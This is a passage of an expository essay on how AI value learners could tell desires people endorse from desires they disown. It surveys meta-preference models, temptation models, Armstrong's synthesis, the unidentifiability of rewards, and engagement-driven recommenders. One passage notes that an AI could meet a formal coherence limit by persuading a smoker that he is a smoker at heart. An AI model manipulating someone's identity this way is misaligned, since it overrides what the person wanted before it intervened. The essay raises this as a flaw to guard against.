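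The learner could instead estimate whether the person would still disapprove of the desire without social pressure. If heroin carried no stigma, the user would probably still want to quit for his children's sake. If the gay man's family and church accepted him, he might stop minding his attraction to men, which would suggest that he had mostly been afraid of losing them.

It is hard to decide how much pressure the learner should imagine away. If it removes only the penalties a man faces today, and he absorbed the norm as a child, he will still condemn himself, and the learner will count that condemnation as his own. If it also removes his upbringing, the disapproval may disappear, but so may his faith and much else he cares about, and the learner will be relying on the judgment of a man who never existed.

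## Ways to represent both in one model

A designer can include endorsement in a model as one more item on the list of things a person values, as a second ranking above the first, or as a correction that the model makes when it combines the person's values into a single function. Each option handles some cases that the others get wrong.

### What a plain utility function leaves out

Economists usually build utility functions from preferences between pairs of options. Sotala describes such a preference as a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns a decision, without showing how the decision is made. That suits an economist who wants to predict sales and doesn't care why people buy things, but Sotala argues that it makes preferences a poor definition of human values. He considers this problem more serious than the well-known finding that people's choices are inconsistent.

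A utility function that simply fits a person's choices leaves out inner conflict, among other things. In a test for young children called Less Is More, a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the treats from the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to those choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers didn't report how the children felt about losing, but Sotala thinks it safe to presume they wouldn't have liked this description of their preferences.

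A utility function also leaves out how an experience feels. The brain processes wanting and liking separately, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala's intuition is that behaviour people both want and like should matter more than behaviour they only want.

His other two complaints are that a black box doesn't explain how preferences change or how they should extend to new situations. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A model that recorded only the old preference, without the reasons for it, couldn't have inferred that the change would seem reasonable.

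*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption that preferences are the basis of alignment. It argues in part that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, such as the difference between finding an act cruel and merely ranking it low. Most formal models of endorsement instead keep preferences and add structure to them.

### One utility function that includes the self

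The smallest change is to keep a single utility function and let its inputs include facts about the person. Wentworth's reply to Byrnes on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* takes this approach by giving X and "me pursuing X" separate values.

Armstrong gives an example of why such inputs are useful. He wants to understand how black holes work. He also wants some human to understand them, which is a separate preference because someone else could satisfy it. A utility function whose only input was the state of human knowledge would represent the two as one preference.

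A model can combine values about oneself with other values without simply adding them. *Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example of Armstrong's method, describes two robots that sort objects in the same room. Partway through the job, one robot cares about doing at least as much as the other. If it has contributed a and the other has contributed b, its utility is roughly the smaller of 2a and a + b. When it is behind, with a = 4 and b = 10, its utility is 8. One more unit of its own work raises this to 10, but one more unit from the other robot adds nothing. When it is ahead, with a = 10 and b = 4, one more unit from either robot raises its utility by the same amount.

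The person then chooses whatever has the highest total. Suppose a cigarette is worth 8 to a smoker, the harm to his health −3, and the thought of himself smoking −4. The total is 1, so he smokes. But the model then implies that he values smoking most, all things considered, so it represents Frankfurt's unwilling addict as someone who weighed the options and got what he wanted.

Sotala encountered this problem with his own definition of values. He would represent an addict's desire to quit as an entry of the same sort, a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user. He grants that this doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and suggests borrowing from theories in which separate parts of the mind pursue short-term and long-term reward.

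A designer could instead assume that the smoker sometimes picks the option with the lower total by mistake. The model would then need a way to tell which actions are mistakes. The obvious way is to count the ones he disowns, but then the model still depends on what he endorses.

The entries also have to be specific. The reluctant sadist always refrains, so "I hurt people" is never true of him. If he objects to having the urge, the function also needs an entry for "I want to hurt people."

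### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formalized such entries in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). In Jeffrey's decision theory, people have preferences between propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition. A person can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference, without contradiction, because the two preferences compare different things. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed that people can rank whole preference rankings. Someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more places a ranking they don't have above the one they do.

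We can write both ideas as a ranking over pairs, where each pair combines what happens with what the person prefers at the time. Here are the rankings for two smokers, with the best pair at the top of each.

| Place | Unwilling smoker | Willing smoker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstains, prefers abstaining | Smokes, prefers smoking |
| 2 | Smokes, prefers smoking | Abstains, prefers abstaining |
| 3 | Abstains, prefers smoking | Abstains, prefers smoking |
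| 4 | Smokes, prefers abstaining | Smokes, prefers abstaining |

The willing and unwilling smokers both prefer smoking today and can't change that right away, so each compares only the two pairs that contain this preference, and both smoke. If someone offers them a pill that would make them prefer abstaining, only the unwilling smoker takes it.

This design can also separate instrumental from independent endorsement by comparing two pairs in which a child does equally well but the parent loves the child in only one. A parent who ranks the pairs equally approves of the love only as a means of helping the child.

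A person's ranking of their own preferences can also be incomplete. Frankfurt's wanton, who has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on, can rank smoking above abstaining without ranking the preferences themselves. Sen explicitly allowed for partial rankings of rankings.

The drawback of pairing each meal with a ranking is that the number of pairs grows quickly. Three meals have 6 possible rankings (ignoring ties), which makes 18 pairs. Ten meals have more than 3.6 million rankings and over 36 million pairs. The series also doesn't have to stop at the second level. The 6 rankings of three meals can themselves be ranked in 720 ways, and Watson could ask why a person should defer to any of them.

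A more practical weakness is that the ranking leaves out the effort of resisting a desire. The unwilling smoker ranks "abstains, prefers smoking" below "smokes, prefers smoking", so he smokes whenever he prefers smoking. If he gets through a day without a cigarette, the model implies that he preferred to abstain that day. It cannot represent someone who wanted a cigarette all day, resisted, and found it exhausting.

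### Temptation on the menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, designed a model for exactly that person. Their example is someone who plans in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger by midday. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist. The model therefore has her choose a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

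U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the meals on the menu. The function u gives the value of each meal if it were the only one on offer, and v gives the strength of the urge to eat it. Gul and Pesendorfer call these the commitment ranking and the temptation ranking. For a value learner, u can stand for what the person endorses and v for the urge.

Rearranging the formula shows that if she eats x while y is the most tempting thing available, she gets u(x) minus the difference v(y) − v(x). Gul and Pesendorfer interpret that difference, the temptation she passes up, as the cost of self-control.

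Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0. Cake has u = 2, and its v is either 2 or 4.

| Menu | Value if v(cake) = 2 | Value if v(cake) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| {salad} | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 |
| {salad, cake} | max(5, 4) − 2 = 3 | max(5, 6) − 4 = 2 |
| {cake} | (2 + 2) − 2 = 2 | (2 + 4) − 4 = 2 |

With the weaker urge, she eats the salad from the joint menu, because 5 beats 4. She still loses 2 units by resisting the cake, so she would rather not be offered it. With the stronger urge, she eats the cake, because 6 beats 5, so the joint menu is worth no more to her than a menu with only cake. She switches from salad to cake when the urge passes 3.

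No single ranking of meals can produce either column. Someone with one ranking and no temptations judges a menu by the best meal on it, because they can ignore the rest. Adding cake to {salad} leaves the menu's value unchanged if they prefer salad and raises it if they prefer cake. An extra option never makes them worse off, but in both columns it makes this diner worse off.

A utility function that included facts about the self could match her preferences by giving "eats salad while there is cake on the table" its own, lower score. But it would need a separate score for every combination of meal and menu, with no rule connecting them. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus. Gul and Pesendorfer's model determines the value of every menu from only 20 numbers, a u and a v for each dish.

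Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's preferences between menus fit the formula, with its two rankings, if and only if they satisfy four conditions. Three adapt the usual requirements of expected utility theory, such as that preferences are complete and contain no cycles. The fourth, *set betweenness*, concerns temptation. It requires that someone who likes menu A at least as much as menu B likes the combined menu no more than A and no less than B.

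In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner's tastes stay the same from morning to lunchtime, and removing the cake makes the diner better off. In an older approach, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced in 1955, the morning self and the lunchtime self want different things, so removing the cake helps one at the expense of the other. Other models split the person into an impulsive system and a reflective one, as Jon Kleinberg and colleagues do for users of online platforms.

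Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a limiting case, in which self-control is so hard that the person always takes the most tempting option but still judges the result by u. This fits the unwilling addict well, since he takes the drug every time but would plainly be better off in a world without it.

Some ordinary kinds of temptation break the set-betweenness rule. Suppose ice cream has the same u and v as the cake in the weaker case, so {salad, cake} and {salad, ice cream} are both worth 3. A menu with all three must then also be worth 3, because only the most tempting item counts. The rule therefore excludes someone who finds several desserts harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge this, and also that temptation may be random, so that a person can't be sure which dish will tempt them. They set such cases aside to keep their model close to the standard one. Dekel, Lipman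 and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness rules out too much.

For endorsement, the bigger limitation is that u and v assign values to meals, and neither assigns a value to having the urge. We can work out what losing the urge would be worth, since cutting v(cake) from 2 to 0 raises the value of the joint menu from 3 to 5. But the answer depends entirely on how much utility the person loses by resisting. A priest who wants to keep feeling the pull of the life he gave up, because he thinks the sacrifice would be empty without it, looks irrational in this model. A sadist alone on an island, with nobody to hurt and so nothing to resist, would have no reason in this model to want his urge gone.

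### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda combines preferences of every level into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions.

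1. The AI looks for *partial preferences* in the person's own mental models. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight, which is its intensity.
2. It sorts them into preferences about the world, preferences about the person's own identity, meta-preferences, and preferences about the synthesis itself.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered.
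4. It puts the weights on a common scale and adds the preferences up.
5. It combines the meta-preferences in the same way, uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, and adds everything up again.
6. It lets preferences about the synthesis, such as a philosopher's wish for simple values, adjust the method. The designers can then check the result for disasters.

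To find preferences the person isn't currently thinking about, the AI considers how they would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants the questions short because a long explanation might create the preference the AI is trying to measure. He would also usually give less weight to answers about very strange situations.

The fifth step uses endorsement, and Armstrong's examples of fear show why endorsement should change weights by degrees. People want to keep their fear of touching a fire, while some people who fear flying would happily lose that fear. Fear on fairground rides falls in between, because few people want to be paralysed with terror, but a ride that felt perfectly safe would be no fun.

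*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the arithmetic for a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's preference for a cube being in the cube bin rather than the egg bin has a weight of 20, and its matching preference about eggs has a weight of 17. It also has two weak preferences about a conveyor belt, with weights of 2 and 1. On the first pass, these produce a penalty of 4.44 whenever a cube leaves the room on the belt.

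The robot has two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is to treat cubes and eggs symmetrically. It lowers the weight of the cube preference from 20 to 19 and raises that of the egg preference from 17 to 18. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal. The second, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces both conveyor-belt preferences to zero, which removes the whole penalty of 4.44. It can do this because it acts on the weights of the preferences behind the penalty, which are only 2 and 1. A meta-preference of the same weight against the preference about cubes and bins would only lower that preference from 20 to 18.

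Armstrong intends this. He says that a vague wish to conform to some standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person, even though the wish is at a higher level.

For a single choice, lowering a weight has much the same effect as adding a negative entry for the self. The smoker's craving has a weight of 8, and if his disapproval takes away 4, both designs leave 4. They differ when the disapproval is stronger than the craving. With a disapproval of 10, a sum would leave −2, as though the smoker found cigarettes unpleasant. In the toy model, a weight can't go below zero, so disapproval can eliminate a craving but can't turn it into an aversion.

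The synthesis has trouble with preferences that refer to themselves. "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is a simple meta-preference, so it seems to reduce its own weight. Armstrong mostly avoids this by ordering meta-preferences so that each refers only to those below it, and he leaves the self-referential ones as an open problem. A more worrying case in practice is that people tend to reject values imposed on them. If an AI announces "this is what you really prefer", many people will reject the claim just because the AI made it.

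A commenter thought the third step was much harder than Armstrong suggested. The commenter values positive conscious experience but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having any, so he can't say how to extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier stage, working out what the person's concepts refer to.

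Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when an AI modifies itself, which messier collections of preferences may not. But the finished function no longer contains the levels that went into it. A craving of 8 with a disapproval of 4 comes out the same as a craving of 4 with no disapproval, so an AI with only the final function couldn't tell which person would welcome help to quit.

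### What each design can express

| Design | What it represents | How a choice comes out | What it cannot express | Separates instrumental from independent endorsement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function that includes the self | Scores for outcomes and for facts about oneself | Highest total | Acting against one's values, unless it adds a theory of mistakes | Only with a separate entry for having the value |
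| Ranking over pairs | Outcomes combined with one's own preferences | Best pair that is available now | The effort of resisting a desire | Yes, by holding fixed what the value is about |
| Gul and Pesendorfer's menu model | A commitment ranking and a temptation ranking | Highest u + v on the menu | Approval of an urge, apart from what resisting it costs | No |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Weighted preferences, some of them about other preferences | Highest utility after reweighting | In the finished function, why a weight is low | Not unless the AI looks for the reason behind a meta-preference |

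The last column matters most for Armstrong's design, because approval can raise a weight in that design. Suppose a parent's love for their child has a weight of 10, and the parent's approval of that love has a weight of 2. Raising the weight of the love to 12 would count part of it twice if the approval is instrumental, but may be justified if the approval is independent.

Armstrong addresses similar errors elsewhere. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, his procedure records the desire to be happy and respected, and drops the desire for the date if the belief is wrong. He also wants to prevent preferences from reinforcing themselves through feedback. Treating meta-preferences the same way would mean identifying the purpose of each one before letting it change any weights.

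### When the preferences themselves change

All four designs describe a person at one time or over one lunch. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) model preferences as changing while people use AI systems. They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Frankfurt's higher-order desires belong to the identity layer. Together, the layers form a state, θ. The AI's actions affect how θ, the world and the person's beliefs change from one moment to the next.

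Kanwal and Tran use the word "meta-preferences" for limits on what the AI may do to a person over time. One of these is *inner coherence*. The AI adds up the disagreement D between the layers over the whole interaction and must keep the total within a tolerance ε:

Σ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here t counts the steps, s is the person's situation (including their beliefs), and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight. Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person isn't too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by the preferences they have at the end.

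Suppose a smoker's short-term wants would lead him to smoke on 90% of occasions, and his idea of who he is would lead him to smoke on 10%. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure such a disagreement. One of them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical layers to 1 for layers with nothing in common, and is 0.53 here. It falls to 0 if the AI helps him lose the craving, so that both layers are at 10%, but also if the AI persuades him that he is a smoker at heart, so that both are at 90%. He may be entirely content with the second outcome, so it could satisfy reflective endorsement as well.

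Kanwal and Tran also want AI influence to be well grounded in fact and to stay within limits on manipulation. Those requirements would have to rule out the second route, because the two formulas measure only whether a person's layers agree and whether the person is satisfied afterwards. Neither formula gives special weight to what the smoker wanted to become before the AI started talking to him.

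## Telling the two apart from choices and reports

All of these models need numbers, such as the strength of a smoker's craving and of his disapproval. A learner has to estimate these numbers from what he does and says. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that it could do this from observation alone, however long it watched him.

### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a reward function from someone's behaviour. It usually assumes that people choose the best actions for their goals, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without knowing how rational the person was.

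They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. Together the two produce a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know π completely, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It still has to work backwards to p and R, and three pairs fit any person at all:

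1. The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless of the reward function.
2. The person wants to do exactly what they do. R gives 1 to the action that π picks in each situation and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

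Suppose a smoker buys a pack of cigarettes every morning and throws away what is left every night. According to the first pair, he acts purely from habit. According to the second, he is perfectly rational and values both buying cigarettes in the morning and throwing them away at night. According to the third, he hates doing both and always acts against his own values. Most observers would prefer a fourth pair, in which he wants to quit and keeps giving in. A fifth pair, in which he wants the exact opposite and his planner gets everything backwards, predicts the same purchases as the fourth.

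When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a pair needs only a little more code to produce π, by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three odd pairs can be produced by adding a few lines to a program for π, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.

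The sensible pair is probably much more complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of that effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Its mirror image is about as complex, so simplicity can't distinguish those two pairs either.

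Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and support this with examples such as the chocolate. If they are right, a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they plan that it can't get from observation. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Without any normative assumptions, a learner can't rule out doing great harm. Whatever it does, the person might have a reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

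### What endorsement adds to the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann's setup doesn't include endorsement. Adding it gives the learner a third unknown, which behaviour may not constrain at all. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts take the same drug, and their cravings may be equally strong. Even if a learner found the right planner and reward function for both men, it still couldn't identify which one was glad of his addiction.

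Endorsement sometimes affects what people do. For example, the unwilling addict may book himself into a clinic. But the learner can always explain the booking without endorsement, by attributing it to another held value, such as the addict's fear of losing his job.

Asking the smoker raises the same problem, because talking is also behaviour. "I wish I'd never started" is one more action in his policy π, and the learner needs another planner to describe how people turn approval and disapproval into words. A smoker may say it because he means it or because he wants to please his doctor. Even sincere answers vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

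A learner therefore needs assumptions about how people fall short of what they want and about how their approval shows. Some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others, and interpreting some data depends on them less.

### What a detour reveals

One approach is to assume that people have a particular weakness. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that a model could predict a reluctant smoker's behaviour very well and still miss what he values. The paper assumes that people may discount the future *hyperbolically*, which means dividing the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

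This kind of discounting makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by thirty days, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they take the $100 instead.

Evans and colleagues apply this to a diner who is walking to a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a donut shop. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a donut gives 6 units of utility on arrival and −2 a step later, while the café gives nothing on arrival and 10 a step later. When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five:

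donut: 6/4 − 2/5 = 1.1

café: 10/7 ≈ 1.4

She heads for the café. At the donut shop's door, the café is still two steps away:

donut: 6/1 − 2/2 = 5

café: 10/4 = 2.5

She goes in and eats a donut. Evans and colleagues call this diner *naive* because she didn't foresee that her preference would change. A *sophisticated* diner with the same tastes foresees the change and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

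The learner models many possible diners, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendency to make random errors. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then updates by Bayes' rule. In one test, the diner ate donuts on two trips and went to the café on one. A learner that assumed no impatience inferred that she preferred donuts and that her trip to the café was a random error. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allowed for impatience, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café.

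They also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain the two routes. The highest-rated explanations were that the naive diner had given in to temptation and the sophisticated one had avoided it. So the method can reproduce ordinary judgements about a stranger, although those judgements have their own biases, as the research on the true self found. The experiment is more than ten years old and models a diner on a small grid, so it illustrates a kind of inference but provides little evidence about what current AI systems could infer.

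The learner's conclusion also depends on what it counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues say that the diner prefers the café if it gives her more total utility, without discounting for delay. This normative assumption can be wrong. For example, a diner who thinks she plans too much, and is delighted whenever a donut shop distracts her, would take the same route as the naive diner.

The detour is better evidence of disapproval, because the sophisticated diner takes a longer route to keep herself from acting on a later desire. It still isn't conclusive. If the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

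### Choosing against an appetite

A person can act against an appetite without disowning it. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

Neither explanation implies that Alice disapproves of her love of ice cream. She may be happy to have it and care more about her health. If she were offered a healthy ice cream and ate it with pleasure, her choice of vegetables would have reflected two held values, with no conflict about either. If she refused it because she wanted to stop caring about sweet things, the assistant would have some evidence of disapproval. The assistant can't tell which case holds from her original choice alone.

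Marklund and colleagues show how much damage such a misreading can do, though their subject is means and ends rather than endorsement. In their example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state, and after each success it must wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 200, the intermediate state is worth −1, and the wait lasts 98 steps. The full cycle then yields 199 every 100 steps, or about 2 per step.

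Suppose the learner sees the person working to reach the intermediate state and mistakenly gives that state a reward of 10. The learner then calculates that staying there earns 10 per step, while completing the cycle earns only 210/100 = 2.1 per step. This error, a twentieth of the goal's worth, is enough to make the learner stay there forever, and the person loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

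A common method of learning rewards can produce this error. People say which of two short pieces of behaviour they prefer, and the method assumes that they consider only the rewards within each piece. But people also consider what each piece is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps, the method treats a state's expected future benefits as its immediate reward, even with unlimited comparisons.

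### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Websites and apps record far more choices than any experiment, and many treat time spent as a sign of what users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, even though the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

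Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, the impulsive self continues automatically with probability p. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

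benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the considered self wants to be there. The second covers the time when it has lost interest but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. The considered self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

The table shows some results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

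| Content | Average items viewed | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting for 10 items, never hard to leave (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for 10 items, hard to leave (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for 10 items, very hard to leave (p = 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for 14 items, never hard to leave (p = 0) | 14 | 7 |

A platform that recorded only session length would treat the second and fourth rows as equally good, even though one benefits the user seven times as much as the other. If the platform kept making the first kind of content harder to leave, sessions would lengthen until p reached 5/6, where the user gets nothing from the visit. Past that point the user would quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only p, the longest sessions always give the user zero benefit.

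Content that is hard to leave isn't necessarily bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rose from 1.5 to 1.7 as p rose from 0 to 0.5, the average benefit would go up from 5 to 6.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it treats what they do as what they want. They state openly their normative assumption that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Few people would object to this assumption for a guest who is tired of crisps, but it is less obviously right for a manager whose considered self plans every evening around work and who is glad when an impulse makes him ring a friend.

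### What return visits add

In that model, the considered self decides whether to visit, so that decision should be more informative than anything the user does after arriving. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta try to use this in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), where they call the impulsive self "System 1" and the considered self "System 2".

They allow for impulsive visits too, but assume that the two kinds of visit have different timing. A session full of gossip may bring someone back an hour later, while a session that taught them to fix a bike may bring them back for weeks. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

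rate(t) = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is the background rate of visits, and the sum is over past sessions, each at a time t′. The number a₁ measures how strongly the session appealed to impulse, and a₂ measures how useful it was. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the impulse effect fades faster.

Agarwal and colleagues use rates of β₁ = 4 for impulse and β₂ = 1 for usefulness in most of their simulations. At these rates, 98% of the extra visits that come directly from impulse happen within one unit of time, compared with 63% of those from usefulness. A learner can therefore estimate the two effects from the timing of return visits. They prove that, with enough data, the estimates approach the true values. The proof requires that the two rates differ, that the learner already knows the features of each item, and that what the platform shows doesn't depend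 on the timing of the user's earlier visits.

They tested the method only on simulated users whose behavior followed the model. The estimates improved with more data, and recommendations based on estimated usefulness gave users the most benefit possible in the simulation. Recommendations based on both impulse and usefulness gave almost half as much benefit once impulse and usefulness conflicted slightly. The method could hardly tell the effects of impulse and usefulness apart when they faded at the same rate.

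It also needs a lot of data. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions, although Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from similar users.

Addiction is the bigger problem for identifying endorsed values. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. In their model, a slow, lasting pull to return indicates usefulness, and a smoker who buys cigarettes at the same shop every morning for thirty years shows that pull. So return visits may distinguish a lasting want from a passing impulse, but they can't show whether the person approves of that want.

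### Asking users about what they saw

A platform could ask users what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. Users saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

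The table gives the differences between the tweets the algorithm chose and the latest tweets, in standard deviations. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility the tweet expressed towards the other political side (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
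| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Users also said they slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, so engagement and stated preferences mostly agreed. They differed on politics, where the algorithm favoured tweets that users said they would rather not see.

A user who says they don't want to see a tweet may find it boring, or may find it irresistible and wish they didn't. Only the second user has a desire they disown. A learner could start to tell the two users apart by comparing their answers with their behaviour, since the bored user scrolls past such tweets and the other keeps stopping to read them. But wanting to see fewer angry tweets isn't quite the same as disapproving of one's appetite for them.

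Survey answers aren't necessarily more thoughtful than clicks, either. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users may endorse that hostility or may never have considered it.

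The feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had picked, so there may have been few friendly tweets from the other side to choose. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Limits people set for themselves

The sophisticated diner's detour is an example of *commitment*, in which a person restricts their own later choices. Commitment is some of the best behavioural evidence about endorsement because, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people benefit from removing an option only if it tempts them.

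Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, offered people such a restriction in a randomised experiment on social media. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief that summarises the experiment without adding new data, the experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods. One group could set a daily time limit for each app, and usually couldn't override it straight away. Another group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one period.

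Giving people the option to set limits substantially reduced their use. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reported that the payments and the limits both brought people's screen time closer to what they had called ideal. Participants also said that they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate. These answers matter because they match people's choice to set limits. Someone who called less screen time ideal only because it sounds respectable would have little reason to lock their own phone.

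The payments are weaker evidence about endorsement, since someone content with their habits may still give up an hour of social media for $2.50. But they do provide some evidence about held values. People who had been paid still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that using it strengthens the desire to use it. Some of the desire that a learner measures may therefore result from earlier use.

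How much should one limit change a learner's mind? Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of users disown some of their use. Of these, 70% set a limit when they can, compared with 20% of contented users, who may be curious or want to please the researchers. Then

P(disowns | limit) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.7

P(disowns | no limit) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.2

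Setting a limit is good evidence of disapproval, and declining one is good evidence of contentment. But Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Like the naive diner, someone may disapprove of scrolling until midnight but not set a limit because they expect to stop at ten. If this cut the share of unhappy users who set limits from 70% to 35%, the probability of disapproval would be 0.54 for someone who set a limit and 0.35 for someone who declined, so the learner could conclude much less from either choice.

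A limit also shows only that a person doesn't want to act on a desire beyond a certain point, not that they want to lose the desire. Someone who allows themselves thirty minutes of videos a day may be very fond of watching them.

The learner also can't tell from a commitment where the disapproval behind it came from. A gay man who is ashamed of his attraction to men might block every dating app on his phone, and someone with an eating disorder might lock the kitchen. To treat such commitments as endorsements, the learner has to assume that people think more clearly when they set limits than when they break them. That is plausible for most people who lock a phone at night, but it is still a normative assumption.

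In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider ways to help users act on their long-run preferences. A limit that users choose for themselves does this without anyone else having to decide what those preferences are.

### Interviews about past choices

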